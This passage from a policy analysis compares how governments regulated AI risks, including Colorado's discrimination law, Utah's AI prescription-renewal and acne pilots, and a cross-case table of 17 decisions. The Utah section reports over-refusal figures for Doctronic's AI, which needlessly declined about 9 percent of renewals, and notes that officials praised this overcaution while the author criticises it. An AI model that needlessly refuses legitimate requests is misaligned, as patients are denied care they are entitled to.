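| Who bears the burden of proof? | Shared. Companies had to assess their systems, but the attorney general had to prove a lack of reasonable care | The government, which must prove a violation, or the applicant, who must prove discrimination under older law |
| Was there a benefit test? | No | No. Legislators responded to concerns about cost without a required comparison |

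SB 24-205 was a mixed case that leaned towards precaution, since it required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. SB 26-189 is also mixed, but it mostly leaves finding discrimination to the people who suffer it.

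## AI that prescribes medicine in Utah

Colorado legislators cut back their discrimination law before anyone had data on how it worked. Utah officials are also relaxing protections, namely the rules on who may prescribe medicine, but in stages while doctors check the results. Their pilots are the clearest example of cost-benefit balancing among the eight cases, although the state has so far learned much more about safety than about benefits.

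Medicine was already regulated with strong precaution. A new drug needs FDA approval, and many drugs also require a prescription from a licensed professional. The prescription rule can also harm patients. Those who run out of blood-pressure tablets may need an appointment to get a renewal that any doctor would grant, and some stop taking the tablets instead.

### Utah's regulatory sandbox

In 2024 Utah's legislature passed Senate Bill 149, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it suspend state rules for companies testing AI products. Lawyers call this a regulatory sandbox.

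A company in any industry may apply for an agreement if a state rule blocks its AI product, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement covers one product and a defined set of tasks for up to 12 months. The office may extend it twice, by up to 12 months each time, and may end it at any time for any reason. Each year the office reports its findings to the legislature, which can then decide whether to change the rule for everyone.

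### Renewing prescriptions

Doctronic, a start-up with a health chatbot, signed an agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promised not to pursue the company for practising without a licence, or to discipline its doctors for being the named prescribers on renewals that the AI had approved. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue. The office requires companies to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI errors.

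The agreement listed 192 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label.
2. The system checks the prescription against a national database.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in the patient's health.
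4. It sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy, or passes the case to a physician.

The system cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at first, according to Medical Economics (2026).

Under the agreement, a physician would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, then review every decision after it was made for the next 1,000. After that, physicians would check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The office later tightened the rule to require 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group moves to the next stage. Under the original rule, nearly all of the first 250 patients could have been taking blood-pressure drugs, and hardly any blood thinners.

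### Results from the renewal pilot

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports figures for the first five months, when a physician still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. If that physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. Converted into outcomes for every 100 requests, the results were roughly these:

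| Outcome | Requests out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI declined and the physician agreed | 19 |
| AI declined and the physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

Unnecessary refusals were about four times as common as renewals that neither physician accepted. State officials described this overcaution as good, but every unnecessary refusal makes a patient wait, and the pilot is meant to reduce waiting. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would probably also make it approve more that it should refuse.

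The agreement rate rises to 97 percent if approval by either physician counts, but this figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Legion Health, which runs a similar pilot for psychiatric medicines, must exceed 98 percent agreement in its first 250 cases and reach 99 percent in the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's results would miss those targets with or without the second physician's approvals.

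After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The worst disagreements between the AI and physicians carried a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately tricking the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

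### Nolla Health's acne pilot

A renewal follows a decision a doctor has already made. On October 5, 2026, Utah went further and let an AI system from the company Nolla Health diagnose acne and write the first prescription. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels and cannot prescribe pills. It must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding or has severe acne.

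ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages in the one-year pilot:

| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Next 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, every day |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

The state's rules for such pilots require two physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage. A company can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time and the system has never missed a case it should have refused. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

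The published performance figures for Nolla's system come from the company and predate the launch. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, and its chief medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases. Doctronic's experience is a reason for caution about such figures. Before its pilot, Doctronic reported 99.2 percent agreement on treatment plans in 500 urgent-care cases, but physicians in Utah at first accepted only 91 percent of its recommended renewals. The tasks were different, but the Utah figure was more relevant to patients in the pilot.

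### What 100 or 500 reviewed cases can detect

If the AI makes a serious error with probability p, independently in each case, the probability that n cases contain no serious errors is (1 − p)^n. If reviewers find none, the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this probability 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

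If there are no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. That limit falls to 0.6 percent after 500 patients without an error, and to 0.5 percent after all 600.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 cases | Chance of at least one error in 500 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
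| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The stages limit harm to patients while the regulator learns how often the AI makes errors. A physician can stop any first-stage error before the patient gets the prescription. If the first 100 cases are clean, the error rate is probably below 3 percent, so the second stage should expose no more than about 15 of its 500 patients to an error. Most of those errors would involve a cream that the patient can stop using. In signal detection terms, better tests have moved the risk into the range where a regulator can wait and monitor.

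Reviewers would probably miss a rare but severe harm. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error that happens once in 1,000 cases, they would need to review about 3,000 cases. If they check only 10 percent of prescriptions, the state's minimum for the last stage, reaching that number would take about 30,000 prescriptions. Regulators would more likely learn about such an error from an injured patient.

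The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, the limits double to 6 and 1.2 percent. The state's 95 percent standard is looser than requiring a clean record. A system that physicians agree with in exactly 95 of 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10 percent. If Nolla changes its model substantially, the earlier cases are weak evidence about the new version.

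### Doctors object

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The board said it had learned about the pilot only after it started. State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician still approved every renewal, and they pointed out that the board's role was advisory. The safety argument applies only to the first phase, which the pilot is meant to move beyond.

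The office has since formed a working group with the board. It also brought in outside evaluators when it launched more pilots in October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

The American College of Physicians made a more fundamental objection in a letter to the board's chair. It argued that a renewal request can be the moment when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement between the AI and reviewing physicians does not by itself show that the AI can safely work alone. For Doctronic's results, the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a symptom, the reviewer might agree with it without knowing that anything was missing.

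In May the office considered requiring Doctronic to have access to patients' health records from their regular providers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the information in those records with what clinicians across the country normally have when they renew a prescription. The physicians compared the AI with a doctor who uses the request to check on the patient, while the office compared it with a routine renewal, which, according to Doctronic, often involves no contact with the patient. The physicians' comparison is fairer for patients who would otherwise have seen a doctor, and the office's for those who would otherwise get a routine renewal. The office later told the board that it was strengthening the requirements on health records.

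### The FDA's position

Utah can waive only its own rules. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the reasoning behind its advice. That exemption is hard to apply to an AI that deals directly with patients and issues prescriptions itself.

The FDA has let Doctronic's pilot run for months, but that does not amount to approving the system. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in October whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether the company had the FDA's permission to market it. The approval that both companies announced came from Utah. The office says its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority, and Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs.

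Another federal law allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law". Utah's solution is to put a licensed physician's name on every prescription, even if the physician never saw the case. In January 2025 the Republican congressman David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let an AI system count as a practitioner if a state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The bill suggests that it is at best unclear whether an AI system can count as a practitioner under present law.

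*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, sketches a similar division of labour. One long-term option is to license AI systems somewhat like doctors. The FDA would evaluate their training, and the state would supervise a "digital residency" and discipline them afterwards.

### Why Utah could balance costs and benefits

Prescribing errors are common enough to count, and most are small and reversible, so a regulator can learn something useful about the risk from a few hundred cases. This method does not work for catastrophic risk. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million per trial, a regulator would need about three million trials without a disaster.

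The people who gain are also easy to identify. They include patients in areas short of primary care doctors, who can benefit at once from a renewal that takes minutes. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have such areas. The company's larger claims are weaker. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says that 125,000 people in the United States die preventable deaths each year because patients don't take their medicine, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30 percent of the problem. Some of that difficulty is the price of the drugs, which faster renewals do not change.

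Regulators could also compare the AI with human doctors. According to the slides for the board, physicians agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with one another. If so, much of the 9 percent disagreement at first review may reflect ordinary differences between doctors rather than AI errors. There is no comparable human baseline for loss of control.

The office balances costs and benefits only within limits. It says it becomes less willing to test an AI as the harm from a wrong answer becomes greater and harder to undo, so it keeps controlled substances and emergency care out of the pilots. The merits explanation predicts this pattern.

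Under James Q. Wilson's scheme, we would expect an organised profession to defend a rule that protects its work. Doctors in Utah could not stop the pilots because the legislature had given the decision to an office in the Department of Commerce and left their board with only an advisory role.

### The four coding questions

| Question | Utah's prescribing pilots |
| --- | --- |
| How early? | Officials relaxed an old precautionary rule on limited evidence of safety, then collected more as the pilots ran |
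| How stringent? | Prior approval of each pilot and of every prescription at first, then a duty of care with fewer and fewer checks |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The developer, which must show enough agreement with physicians before it can move to lighter supervision |
| Was there a benefit test? | Partly. Poor safety results can stop a pilot, but no company has to show that the benefits exceed the harms |

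The pilots count as cost-benefit balancing, with precaution for the most dangerous medicines and the patients at highest risk. The office still has to measure the benefits it postponed, such as fewer missed doses and shorter waits. Nolla's pilot ends on October 5, 2027, and without those measurements the legislature would have to decide on a permanent rule with better information about the risks than the benefits.

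## What decided the choice in the eight cases

Several governments made more than one choice about the same risk, so the eight cases contain 17 separate decisions.

| Decision | How early? | How stringent? | Who must make the case? | Benefit test? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls, 2022 | Early | Prior approval, close to a ban | Exporter | No | Strong precaution |
| Chip relaxation, 2026 | Loosened without new evidence | Prior approval, case by case | Exporter | On paper | Mixed |
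| Order on flaw-finding models | Early | Voluntary | Neither side | No | Promise |
| Cryptography pause | Early | Voluntary on paper | In practice the companies | None published | Promise so far |
| SB 1047 | Early | Duty of care and release ban | Shared | No | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Early | Disclosure | Government | No | Mild precaution |
| White House accord | Late for break-ins, early for catastrophe | Voluntary | Neither side | No | Promise |
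| EU, eight original bans | Mostly early | Ban | Mostly government | No | Precaution |
| EU, ban on sexual images | Late | Ban, or duty of care for general tools | Mostly government | No | Mixed |
| EU, high-risk duties | Mixed | Duty of care, postponed | Developer | Partly | Mixed, near balancing |
| EU, general-purpose models | Early | Disclosure, plus duty of care for systemic risk | Developer | No | Precaution |
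| SB 243 on chatbots | Late for deaths, early for causal evidence | Disclosure and some duty of care | Injured user | No | Mixed |
| AB 1064 on chatbots | Same as SB 243 | Ban for minors unless safe | Developer | No | Vetoed |
| Adam's Law | Later than SB 243 | Duty of care | Shared | No | Mixed |
| Colorado, 2024 | Mixed | Duty of care | Shared | No | Mixed, leaning to precaution |
| Colorado, 2026 | Late | Disclosure | Government or applicant | No | Mixed |
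| Utah's prescribing pilots | Relaxed on limited evidence | Prior approval, easing in stages | Developer | Partly | Balancing |

Governments adopted four precautionary rules, seven mixed ones and one that counts as cost-benefit balancing. Three decisions were voluntary, and Governor Newsom vetoed the other two.

None of the 17 decisions had to pass a full benefit test. Officials weighed costs informally, and in five decisions this led them to give up some protection: the two vetoes, the EU's postponement, Colorado's replacement law and the relaxation of chip rules. For all five, officials published no estimate of the harm the lost protection would have prevented.

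The circumstances varied more than the use of benefit tests.

| Decision | Alarm event? | Security framing? | Who pays? | Legal route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls, 2022 | No | Yes | A few chip companies | Agency rule, exempt from prior comment |
| Chip relaxation, 2026 | No | Yes, on both sides | The public, if the military risk is real | Agency rule after a presidential decision |
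| Order on flaw-finding models | Yes, no injuries | Yes, on both sides | A few developers | Presidential order |
| Cryptography pause | Yes, no injuries | Yes | Three developers | Informal request |
| SB 1047 | No | No | A few developers | State bill |
| SB 53 | No | No | A few developers | State law |
| White House accord | Yes, no injuries | Yes, against regulation | Six companies | Signed promise |
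| EU, eight original bans | No | Exempts national security | A few companies, and the police | EU law |
| EU, ban on sexual images | Yes, with victims | No | App makers and xAI | Amendment to EU law |
| EU, high-risk duties | No | Exempts national security | Thousands of companies | EU law, then an amendment |
| EU, general-purpose models | No | No | A few developers | EU law |
| SB 243 on chatbots | Yes, with victims | No | Chatbot companies | State law |
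| AB 1064 on chatbots | Yes, with victims | No | Chatbot companies | State bill |
| Adam's Law | Yes, with victims | No | Chatbot companies | State law |
| Colorado, 2024 | No | No | Most large employers, lenders and landlords | State law |
| Colorado, 2026 | No | No | Rejected applicants, who lose protections | State law, under a federal lawsuit |
| Utah's prescribing pilots | No | No | Patients, if the AI errs | Waiver from a state office |

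Another reader could fill in some of these cells differently. The launch of ChatGPT prompted EU legislators to write rules for general-purpose models, but it does not count here as an alarm event because it drew attention to a new ability rather than a harm. Mythos does count, although it hurt nobody, because it alarmed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. SB 1047 and SB 53 both name biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they do not count as security framing because legislators treated these as hazards for developers to manage and left enforcement to the attorney general.

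The number of precautionary rules depends most on how one classifies the two chatbot laws, SB 243 and Adam's Law. Both followed reported deaths but came before any causal evidence about children. If only causal evidence counts, both laws were precautionary, and the total rises from four to six.

### Alarm events

Seven of the 17 decisions followed an alarming event. Four of them, the ban on sexual images and the three chatbot bills, followed events with identifiable victims. Legislators passed a binding rule in all four cases, although Newsom vetoed one. The other three followed incidents that injured nobody, and all three ended in voluntary arrangements.

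The choice may have depended as much on which government made it as on the victims. The three voluntary arrangements were all U.S. federal, and the four binding rules came from California or the European Union. Members of Congress knew about the same teenagers' deaths as California's legislators but have passed no chatbot law.

The 2022 chip rule is the strongest evidence against alarm events as an explanation, since it was the strictest of the 17 and no incident prompted it. None of the four precautionary rules followed an alarm event, but this is partly by definition, because a rule that follows documented victims is late and so cannot count as fully precautionary, however strict it is.

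Alarm events do explain when governments acted and on what subject, as with the EU's ban on undressing apps after the Grok scandal and the White House's order on hacking after Mythos.

### Security framing

The five decisions with a security argument range from the strictest rule in the table to three promises. The June 2026 order is the hardest to explain by security arguments. Officials described AI hacking as a threat to banks and infrastructure and had a vivid demonstration of it, yet Trump signed an order that restricts no one.

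His advisers who opposed regulation also had a security argument based on the race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this as a central argument against regulation in the United States. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who later blocked Mark Warner's bill on safety reviews, as saying that America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

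Governments that framed a risk as a security threat adopted strict rules when those rules restricted an adversary, as with chip exports to China. When a rule would have restricted their own companies or agencies, the result was a promise or an exemption, like the one for national security in the EU AI Act. The cryptography pause only partly fits this pattern, because American companies stopped their own research without a rule requiring it.

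### Who pays and who gains

James Q. Wilson argued that when a rule helps everyone slightly, the few organised groups that would bear its costs usually defeat it. This fits the veto of SB 1047 and the reopening of chip sales. He also thought such rules need advocates and a scandal to pass, which fits the chatbot laws, because bereaved parents advocated for them and their children's deaths caused a scandal.

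The EU's duties for general-purpose models fit this pattern badly. European executives won a delay for the high-risk rules, which thousands of European companies would have to pay to comply with, but not for the general-purpose duties. Those started on time, even though the few rich developers they covered each had far more at stake and no scandal had turned the public against those developers.

Most of those developers are American. In general, companies did better when the politicians deciding the matter saw them as local employers. Newsom opened the argument in his veto message by citing California's 32 leading AI companies, and Colorado's employers and start-ups had influence with the governor. There are exceptions, since California's chatbot laws bind Californian companies and Utah's doctors could not stop the prescribing pilots. Still, it helps to ask whether those who bear the burden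 of a decision are local, as well as how many of them there are.

### What officials themselves want

Personal preferences mattered most when one person could decide alone. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony after a phone call, reopened chip sales after Jensen Huang lobbied him, and chose a promise rather than a statute to address loss of control.

Newsom's general attitude to AI cannot explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and AB 1064 but later signed SB 53 and Adam's Law, which addressed the same risks with milder rules. His record is the strongest evidence against this explanation.

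The party in power is also a poor predictor of the choice. Biden's administration closed the Chinese market and Trump's reopened it, although Stern and Wiener's remark about the right and security suggested that Republicans would be stricter about AI in the hands of foreign rivals. Republican voters did lean the expected way. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI, the widest partisan gap in the survey.

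The prediction about blame remains untested, because none of the 17 decisions followed an AI danger that the public blamed officials for missing.

### Which law applies

Existing statutes let the Commerce Department shut off chip sales and let Utah's office test AI prescribing, but the White House would probably have needed a new statute to impose anything comparable on loss of control.

This explanation is limited, because the law determines who can act and how fast but leaves the choice to them. In the 2026 chip relaxation, the same bureau used the same statute, again without publicly weighing gains and losses, to loosen restrictions rather than tighten them.

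Who made each decision explains why benefit tests are so scarce. Legislatures or presidents made 13 of the 17 decisions, and no rule requires them to show that benefits justify costs. Agencies made the other four. Executive Order 12866 would normally bind only one of those agencies, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which claimed an exclusion from the order in 2022 and estimated only the paperwork burden in 2026.

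### The merits of each risk

The United States addresses loss of control through an unenforceable accord, though this risk would have the earliest and strictest rules if governments responded to the size of the danger. This is the strongest evidence against the merits explanation. The Utah case supports that explanation best, since officials there loosened supervision only as results came in and kept the most dangerous medicines out.

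A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, offers a version that fits better. It starts from a dilemma described by the British scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harms to control it well, and later, people who depend on it resist control. The article argues that governments succeed when they have both knowledge and control, so they do well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways but struggle with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which fairly describes a frontier model.

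Utah had the knowledge it needed because a wrong prescription is a familiar harm that doctors can count. Colorado and the EU had trouble with control because employers and lenders were already using the programs that the new rules covered. The EU's original bans met less resistance because they restricted little that companies relied on, but the police wanted to keep live facial recognition and won exceptions.

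The article also offers some reason for optimism about frontier models. Engineers made nuclear power and aviation much safer than critics expected, even though serious accidents were too rare to learn much from. They built in redundant safeguards, and a few competent operators ran the systems. Frontier AI also has few developers, but nobody yet knows how to build a dependable safeguard against loss of control.

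### Four close comparisons

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and aimed to prevent the same harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second, which restricted developers less. In New York, Governor Hochul also signed a bill only after legislators agreed to drop a release ban. Because two governors objected to similar provisions, the evidence that the burden on developers decided their choices is stronger than it would be from California alone.

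In its 2026 session, with the same members and governor, Colorado's legislature protected children who use chatbots but cut back its algorithmic discrimination law. The two issues differed in several ways at once, including the evidence victims could show and the number of companies affected. Trump's campaign against state AI laws also spared child safety.

Because all of these point the same way, the comparison cannot show which one mattered. But Mary Louis, the tenant with the low score, was a named victim with a sympathetic story, and her case produced no comparable campaign, so a single identifiable victim does not seem to be enough to start one.

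In Brussels, one law created the ban on sexual images and postponed the high-risk duties. Legislators could ban an undressing app without waiting for technical standards, so the readiness of the rules may explain the difference as much as sympathy for the victims does. The general-purpose rules support this reading. Like the high-risk duties, they had no vivid victims, but they began on schedule, shortly after a code of practice became available.

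The chip decisions had even more in common, since they involved the same agency, statute and adversary, and successive designs from the same company. In 2022 Biden's officials began denying export licenses by default, and in 2025 Trump's administration reopened sales. Both justified their decisions on national security grounds. The differences in 2025 were a president open to persuasion and a chief executive who could reach him. Chinese chipmakers may also have improved, which would weaken the case for controls, but the agency published no finding that they had.

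### Describing the risk differently

In experiments, the way a risk is described has a real but small effect on public support for a rule, though campaigners on all sides act as if the right description could win that support.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Each person read one of three invented political statements about the economic effects of AI and automation, or none. Of those who read none, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

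| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention |
| --- | --- |
| Pessimistic: fewer jobs and worse conditions | +6.7 percentage points |
| Balanced | +4.0 |
| Optimistic: new jobs and higher productivity | −2.6 |

The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Stated support was a poor guide to action, because almost 43 percent said they would sign and only about 3 percent did.

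Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI and the environment on 2,142 Americans. Among people who saw no message, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged about 42 on a scale from −100 to 100. A warning about AI's energy use raised support by 5.4 points. Support was 4.2 points lower among people who saw a message about environmental benefits, but that difference could have been due to chance.

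Neither experiment compared one AI danger with another, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) came closer. In October 2025 the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least motivating. Messages about jobs and children were the most motivating, and messages about existential risk were the least. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The researchers want to mobilise the public. Their method ranks messages but does not measure how much any of them changes support for a law.

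In a study of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their worry about bias, misinformation or lost jobs (Hoes and Gilardi 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). This is evidence against some critics' argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

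Effects of this size cannot explain why governments respond to one risk with a ban and to another with a promise. Majorities of participants wanted intervention before they read anything. Framing probably matters more inside government, where it determines which agency and statute are involved, but all these experiments tested members of the public.

A larger experiment suggests that the public does not distinguish between uses of AI the way governments do. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gap was about the same for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The EU, by contrast, set conditions for employers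 and police forces and exempted the military. The preference for safety held in every country except China, where it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

### What the public fears and what governments regulated

Job losses are among the most common fears about AI. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. Yet none of the 17 decisions limits job losses. The focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest one reason. Participants worried about their jobs but rarely connected the worry to politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A limit on job losses would also put costs on nearly every employer, as Colorado's law did.

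People also worry about losing control of AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though even more were concerned that people would use it to harm others. It also found that 86 percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many want it to protect workers. The US government responded to the control issue with an accord that lets companies choose their own auditors.

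Public concern and binding rules match best on child safety and worst on security. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found the least support, 59 percent, for national-security testing of the most capable models, yet the federal government has acted most on security.

Voters also care less about the race with China than officials do. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was important for the United States to lead in AI.

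Question wording affects such results, but less than one might expect. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A better reason for doubt is that many people support AI rules without treating them as urgent, and officials can ignore a majority that votes on other issues. In a 2025 survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

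### Two cases outside the eight

The eight cases suggest some predictions about other AI risks:

- Governments will go easy on their own military and security uses.
- A rule will stall if somebody sympathetic to those who would pay for it can block it alone.
- Visible victims will bring binding rules sooner than harms that people cannot see.
- Nobody will require a full benefit test.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, support the first two. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion at the United Nations in Geneva, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether its rules will be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon and that the United States,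 Russia and Israel were among those opposed. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified and that works by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal.

Public opinion had little effect here too. A University of Maryland survey (2025) found that a bipartisan majority of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

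This is an easy test because most of the explanations predicted a weak outcome. The merits explanation did not, since the harm is grave and rules get harder to write once many armies own the weapons. A harder test would come if willing countries left the consensus forum, as they did to ban landmines in 1997. They could then agree on strict rules quickly, but the leading military powers would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with landmines.

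Data centres are harder to fit to the pattern. In November 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly all local ballot measures. Earlier that year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent favoured them. Communities were worried at the time about energy costs and other local effects.

No alarm event or named victim was behind these votes, and the argument about racing China favoured building. The rules were still stronger than Colorado's discrimination law would suggest for a harm without dramatic victims. People can see a data centre and their own electricity bill, and the neighbours who bear the costs have a strong reason to organise. This fits Wilson's scheme well. It also mattered that voters decided directly, without needing a governor or president to approve the rule.

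The ballot may also have produced stricter results than voters wanted. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent favoured banning a local data centre if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, 38 percent favoured the ban and 47 percent preferred the data centre. Voters cannot choose that middle option when a measure offers only a restriction or nothing.

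These votes are an imperfect test of precaution towards AI. Some of the harms are local nuisances that officials can measure, and ballot measures appear where opponents have already organised. The prediction about benefit tests is unlikely to fail but uninformative, because voters never have to pass one. The pattern fits national and international decisions, where a few people can stop a rule, better than local votes, where nobody can.

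### How far eight cases can go

Seven of the eight cases are wholly or mainly American, and the other is from the EU. All eight concern risks that somebody tried to regulate or had already regulated. The table therefore excludes any risk that no official took up, which may partly explain why job losses are missing.

The 17 decisions are also not all independent, since one set of EU institutions made four of them and one governor decided five. With so few independent choices, it is easy to find a plausible story for each of the six explanations. A second scorer could easily score several entries differently, since even Hammitt and colleagues' two scorers disagreed noticeably.

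The causes also occurred together. Rules with visible victims usually had organised advocates too, and security arguments appeared mostly in decisions by presidents and federal agencies. Separating their effects would require cases with new combinations, such as a federal statute that follows deaths or a strict rule that follows an incident without injuries.

One of these may soon happen in California. In November 2026 Newsom's office announced steps towards mandatory standards, after AI systems had broken into other companies' computers without physically hurting anyone. If the legislature makes kill switches and audits compulsory, this will be the first of the cases in which an incident without injuries led to a binding rule. That would be evidence against the idea that legislators need human victims before they act, and would make it more likely that the three federal promises were weak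 because of who made them.
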